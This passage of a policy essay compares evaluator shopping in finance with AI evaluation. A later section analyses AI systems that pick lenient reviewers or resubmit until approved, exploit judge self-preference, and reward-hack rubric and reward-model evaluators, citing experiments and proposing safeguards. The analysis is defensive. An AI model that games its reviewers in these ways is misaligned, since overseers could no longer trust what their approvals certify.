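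**Access.** Moody's and S&P can rate an ordinary corporate bond without the issuer's invitation, and a bank must let its examiners in. But an AI evaluator usually needs the developer to provide an unreleased model, internal documents and computing power. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for, according to Stan. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access to future models, even if they take no fee, though nobody has shown that this has changed a verdict. A law can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access, as the Illinois law does for its annual audits.

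**Disagreement.** Developers gain more from shopping when honest experts disagree, and Hadfield and Clark's market would encourage evaluators to use different methods. In one of their examples, three regulators of facial recognition check the data used to train a system, three run statistical tests on its results, and one relies on panels of people. A developer could choose whichever method suited its product. There is little direct evidence of how far AI evaluators' verdicts differ, because their results are hard to compare. The gain from shopping would be smaller if evaluators tended to miss the same problems, which is possible in such a small profession. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of leading models.

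Most of these conditions make AI evaluation more vulnerable than finance, at least for catastrophic risks. A competitive market is more likely to reward good evaluators when the flaws are ordinary ones that users soon discover.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would make developers buy liability insurance instead of hiring an evaluator. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for its mistake, so it has good reason to investigate its clients. A post for the institute adds an argument from fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to count that benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street does. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that helps all of them.

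But developers can shop among insurers too. Each insurer will misjudge the risk somewhat, and the one that underestimates it most will tend to offer the lowest premium. That insurer will soon lose money on claims if accidents are frequent, but if they are very rare, it may collect premiums and take business from more careful competitors for decades.

The strongest objection is that an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million a year. An insurer with $2 billion in capital could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. It would charge the developer for 2 percent of the expected damage and have little reason to prevent the other 98 percent. Its incentive would be the same if the potential damage were $1 trillion.

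Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests that the government cover such losses and charge developers a fee for each large model they train. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would be rewarded for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, which in theory gives each of them a reason to be honest as long as most of the others are. Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout would fill most of the panel with independent experts and might ignore a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The government also couldn't compensate victims of a disaster that destroyed the government itself.

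Existing insurance markets are not very encouraging either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the clients' stated safety controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit cover for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Requiring insurance would achieve little if nobody would sell it, unless lawmakers wanted to stop development.

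Insurers may also need their own evaluators. Proeve argues in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that they will need an independent source of evidence between insurer and developer, much like a credit rating agency between lender and borrower. That would revive the problem of who chooses and pays the rater. An insurer would probably be a better customer than a developer, because it would bear some of the cost of a wrong answer. Insurance therefore seems most useful for moderate, fairly frequent losses, where insurers can learn from claims and afford to pay them.

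### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a fund that selects and pays their assessors. It suggests that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimates that the largest companies would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, so an assessor that displeased one developer would not lose its income.

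Developers as a group might still prefer leniency. If contributions are voluntary, the fund has to keep developers willing to pay, so it may avoid assessors they all dislike. Koivula and Tlaie also want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring the founders together and provide the first money. Under a compulsory levy, developers could not threaten to stop paying, but someone would still have to appoint the people who run the fund. Pooled money also would not give an assessor access to an unreleased model.

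Not all developers oppose the idea. Fathom reports that Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's framework would let each developer hire its own auditor.

### Assignment by government

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each developer. Of the AI proposals, this comes closest to the experiment in Gujarat, although that experiment also paid auditors for accuracy and repeated some of their readings. The fees would be optional, which is a serious weakness because the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

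Assigning evaluators moves the choice from developers to officials, who may have their own reasons to want a particular verdict. A government might favour lenient evaluators to stay ahead of China, or exclude evaluators whose politics it dislikes. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

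Secrecy would make political influence harder to detect. The Cato Institute (2026) criticises a White House testing framework that would keep the criteria and the evaluators' identities from the public. A clearinghouse could reduce this danger by publishing its assignments and choosing at random among qualified auditors. But random choice works badly when few auditors are qualified and each specialises in a different risk. Assigning auditors is still the option with the best evidence, and the case for it is strongest for standard tests that a second auditor can repeat.

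### Rotation and rules for auditors

Koivula and Tlaie also propose that an assessor stop working with a developer after a set period, as company auditors in Britain must. Rotation has much the same strengths and weaknesses here as for rating agencies, but the shortage of assessors is a further obstacle. If only three can do the work, each can expect the developer to return soon and has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rotation helps more if someone other than the developer picks the replacement.

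Brundage and colleagues propose a broader set of safeguards. The person leading an audit should own no shares in the developer, and audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from poor auditors.

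Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small field. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of their fees. A firm that audited only leading AI developers would need at least ten clients to keep each at or below 10 percent, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher. Waiting periods before a developer's former employees can audit it also shrink the pool of auditors. AI companies already lure away many qualified people with lucrative offers, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026).

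Rules can also leave gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, which Brundage and colleagues cite, has an employment check that misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. Stricter disclosure rules could close those gaps, but they could not stop an evaluator from worrying that it would lose access to the next model if it wrote a critical report. Bak-Coleman lists this problem among the standard's failings too.

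The strongest objection to the safeguards is that the developer could still choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for future work. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no specific model because there is little evidence. The paper's many authors may disagree deeply, since they include Ball and people from Fathom, the Institute for Law & AI and an AI insurer.

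## What if an AI system could choose its own evaluator?

An AI system that writes code or reports may need a reviewer's approval before anyone uses its work. The reviewer can be a person or another AI model, and a company may have several of each. Normally the company decides who reviews what. But if the system can influence which reviewer gets its work, or can resubmit it after a refusal, it is in much the same position as a bank choosing a charter or an issuer choosing a rating agency.

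There is very little direct evidence on what would happen. Published work on systems that pick their own judge is hard to find, and research on automated judges has mostly examined how they reach their verdicts, as in the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). The experiments described below measured how much reviewers differ and what happens when a system adapts its work to one of them, but none offered a system several reviewers and recorded which one it chose.

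An AI system could end up with a lenient evaluator without wanting to avoid scrutiny. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. If a system is rewarded when a reviewer approves its work, and its behaviour affects who that reviewer is, training will favour behaviour that leads to the more lenient one. This can happen by trial and error, so the system doesn't have to work out which reviewer is more lenient, as a bank's managers must when choosing an agency. A program that generates many answers and keeps the first one approved has a similar effect without any training.

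### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers approve a certain kind of flawed work 20, 35 and 50 percent of the time. If the company assigns reviewers at random, 35 percent of the flawed work gets through. If the system can choose its reviewer, it can pick the most lenient one and get 50 percent through. If it can submit to all three in turn until one approves, it fails only when all three refuse, which happens 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.50, or 26 percent, of the time, so 74 percent gets through.

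The last column of the table assumes that half of all work is flawed and that each reviewer approves 90 percent of sound work.

| Arrangement | Flawed work approved | Share of approved work that is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 35% | 28% |
| System chooses one reviewer | 50% | 36% |
| System submits until one approves | 74% | 43% |
| All three review and the majority decides | 28% | 22% |

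Submitting again does more damage here than choosing the most lenient reviewer, and it works without knowing who is lenient. But the 74 percent figure depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If the more lenient reviewers approved everything the stricter ones did, submitting to all three would get 50 percent through, the same as going straight to the most lenient.

Automated reviewers fall somewhere in between. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 items, each about how one sentence bears on another. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. With that much overlap, the 74 percent would fall to roughly 60. *SynthAVE*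 (2026) found a higher correlation between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34). Compared with a second judge from the same family, one from a different family therefore gives flawed work a better chance of approval if one favourable verdict is enough, and a worse chance if both verdicts count.

### How much automated reviewers differ

The closest equivalent to the study of rotating bank examiners comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark the same 977 Portuguese exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 below, a gap of 219 points. All twelve ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks. A company that chose its reviewer by these correlations would not notice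 the gap.

On a second set of essays, in English, the models' average marks spanned 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while those of two trained people differed by about 1 percent. Eleven models will spread more widely than two people, but after allowing for this the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much. Updating a model also changed its strictness, in one case by 133 points. The lenient reviewer could be a person, however, since eleven of the twelve models marked the Portuguese essays more harshly than people had. Rewording the marking instructions for the English essays also considerably changed the models' order from strictest to most lenient.

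Reviewers can also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 answers to hard questions, along with the correct answers, and asked which were right. Across different instructions and settings, the models judged correctly 92.7 to 98.3 percent of the time. But on the 124 answers where nearly all of them agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash's only mistakes were approving wrong answers, while three OpenAI models' only mistakes were rejecting correct ones. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, changing only the model reversed the verdict 36.5 percent of the time. The researchers based the correct verdicts partly on the judges' own consensus, so the accuracy figures are less reliable than the figures on disagreement.

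Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient partly because it was grading answers from another Gemini model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality of those answers warranted, and that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B, however, marked its own answers down. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that this makes many earlier estimates of the bias unreliable.

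In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded one another. The panel ranked a small Qwen model last, but that model's own grades placed it in a tie for first. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit marking criteria do not remove this kind of self-preference. A system that could choose its reviewer might therefore do best with a copy of itself, even if that copy was no more lenient than other reviewers towards everyone else's work.

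### Trying again

Submitting unchanged work to the same automated reviewer helps only occasionally. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four models ten times each on identical comparisons, with settings fixed for maximum consistency. Depending on the model, verdicts flipped between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of the time. For the main judge, the rate was about 40 percent on the items where its verdict ever changed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), another judge gave the same verdict all eight times in 91 percent of 774 cases. Most refusals would stand, but borderline work has a real chance of passing on a later try. If a reviewer approves a flawed piece one time in ten, five submissions give it a 41 percent chance of being approved at least once.

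A system can also try again after each refusal. Suppose 30 percent of its attempts are sound, and the reviewer approves 90 percent of sound attempts and 20 percent of flawed ones. Then 27 percent of all attempts are sound and approved, and 14 percent are flawed and approved, so about two thirds of approved work is sound. More attempts make an approval more likely but don't change that proportion. On a harder task where 5 percent of attempts are sound, only 19 percent of approved work would be sound. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows mathematically that wrong refusals only slow the system down, while wrong approvals limit the quality of approved work.

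Experiments with computer code show the same limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models keep trying until their programs passed a basic set of tests, then checked those programs with a fuller set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the fuller ones, and in many cases no number of attempts would have let them match a single attempt by a stronger model. When the researchers counted the harm from faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), 25 of the 69 programs from one small model that passed the public tests failed the final ones, as did 11 of 62 from another.

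### Training against one evaluator

Even a system with only one reviewer can adapt to that reviewer's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because collecting enough human opinions was too expensive, a large reward model supplied the "true" score and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models, either by training or by generating up to 60,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

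The true score rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. When the researchers selected the best of many answers, the true score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement and β reflects how quickly the evaluator's errors outweigh the gains. The true score peaks when *d* equals α/(2β), after which more optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator deliberately, so the formula might not hold for more capable systems.

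Giving the evaluator more data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and found that the best achievable true score rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons the evaluator learned from. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40 percent.

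The same rise and fall occurs when a language model scores answers against a written list of criteria. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the score from the judge used in training climbed to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and then declined. A constant difference in strictness could explain the gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step reduced the decline but did not end it.

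A better evaluator helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that a model had newly satisfied according to its training judge, and measured the share that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With a weak training judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. But judges that ignored the criteria and assessed the answers as a whole still preferred the model from before training, so the criteria had left out something important.

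An imperfect evaluator can be good enough for some tasks. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model that learned programming from a larger model's verdicts scored 0.869 on real tests, against 0.884 for one that learned from the tests. When a smaller model gave the verdicts, performance peaked early and then declined. Each result comes from a single training run. The direction of an evaluator's errors also matters. In a small experiment, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that training exploited evaluators that erred towards approval, while evaluators that erred towards refusal only weakened learning.

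This is neither shopping nor catering, because there is one evaluator and its standard stays the same. If the system could also influence which evaluator it had, training would probably favour the evaluator whose errors were easiest to exploit, which might not be the most lenient one to begin with.

### What carries over from finance

An AI system that chose its own evaluator could benefit from differences in leniency, as banks can. State and federal examiners scored the same banks differently under identical rules, and automated reviewers given the same instructions also score the same work differently. Selecting the most favorable of several honest verdicts biases the result upward, whether a bond issuer or a training process does the selecting. AI systems may exploit these differences faster, because they could submit work thousands of times a day, while banks seldom change regulators.

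The evidence about fees, careers and reputation mostly does not apply to automated reviewers. They collect no fees, have no careers and lose nothing when a mistake comes to light, so they have no reason to favor the system they review unless their developers trained them in a way that rewarded approval. People still have reasons to favor leniency. A company in a hurry may replace a reviewer that delays too much work, and a human reviewer with a long queue may approve doubtful work.

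Unlike with bank examiners, a company can cheaply have all the automated reviewers judge the same work and measure directly how much they differ in leniency. Sunkavalli found that re-marking just 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five changes in strictness that came with new model versions.

### Assignment and records

The most direct safeguard is to assign reviewers in a way the system cannot influence. In the example, this cuts approvals of flawed work from 50 to 35 percent and removes the reward for finding the lenient reviewer. Zhu and colleagues tested a fixed rotation of five judges on a general test of conversation. With rotation, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20 percent of trials, compared with 33 percent when they drew a judge at random each time and 51 percent when one judge did all the grading. Rotation costs no more than a single judge,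 but it cannot correct a bias that all five share. If a system can affect when it submits, a random draw would be safer than a predictable order.

Assigning reviewers does little good if the system can keep submitting until it draws a lenient one. The company also needs a record of every submission and verdict that the system cannot edit and each new reviewer can see. This serves the same purpose as the rule that makes a bank's old regulator warn the new one. The record should show what changed between submissions, because a good system should revise its work after fair criticism. An approval that follows two refusals of the same work deserves less trust than one on the first attempt. If the majority of all three verdicts decides, only 28 percent of the flawed work in the example gets through.

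Neither safeguard stops a system from adapting to mistakes that all its reviewers share. Researchers detected this with a stronger judge that was not used in training. A company can do the same, but it has to keep that judge's verdicts out of the reward and out of any search for approved answers. Otherwise, the system will start adapting to that judge too.
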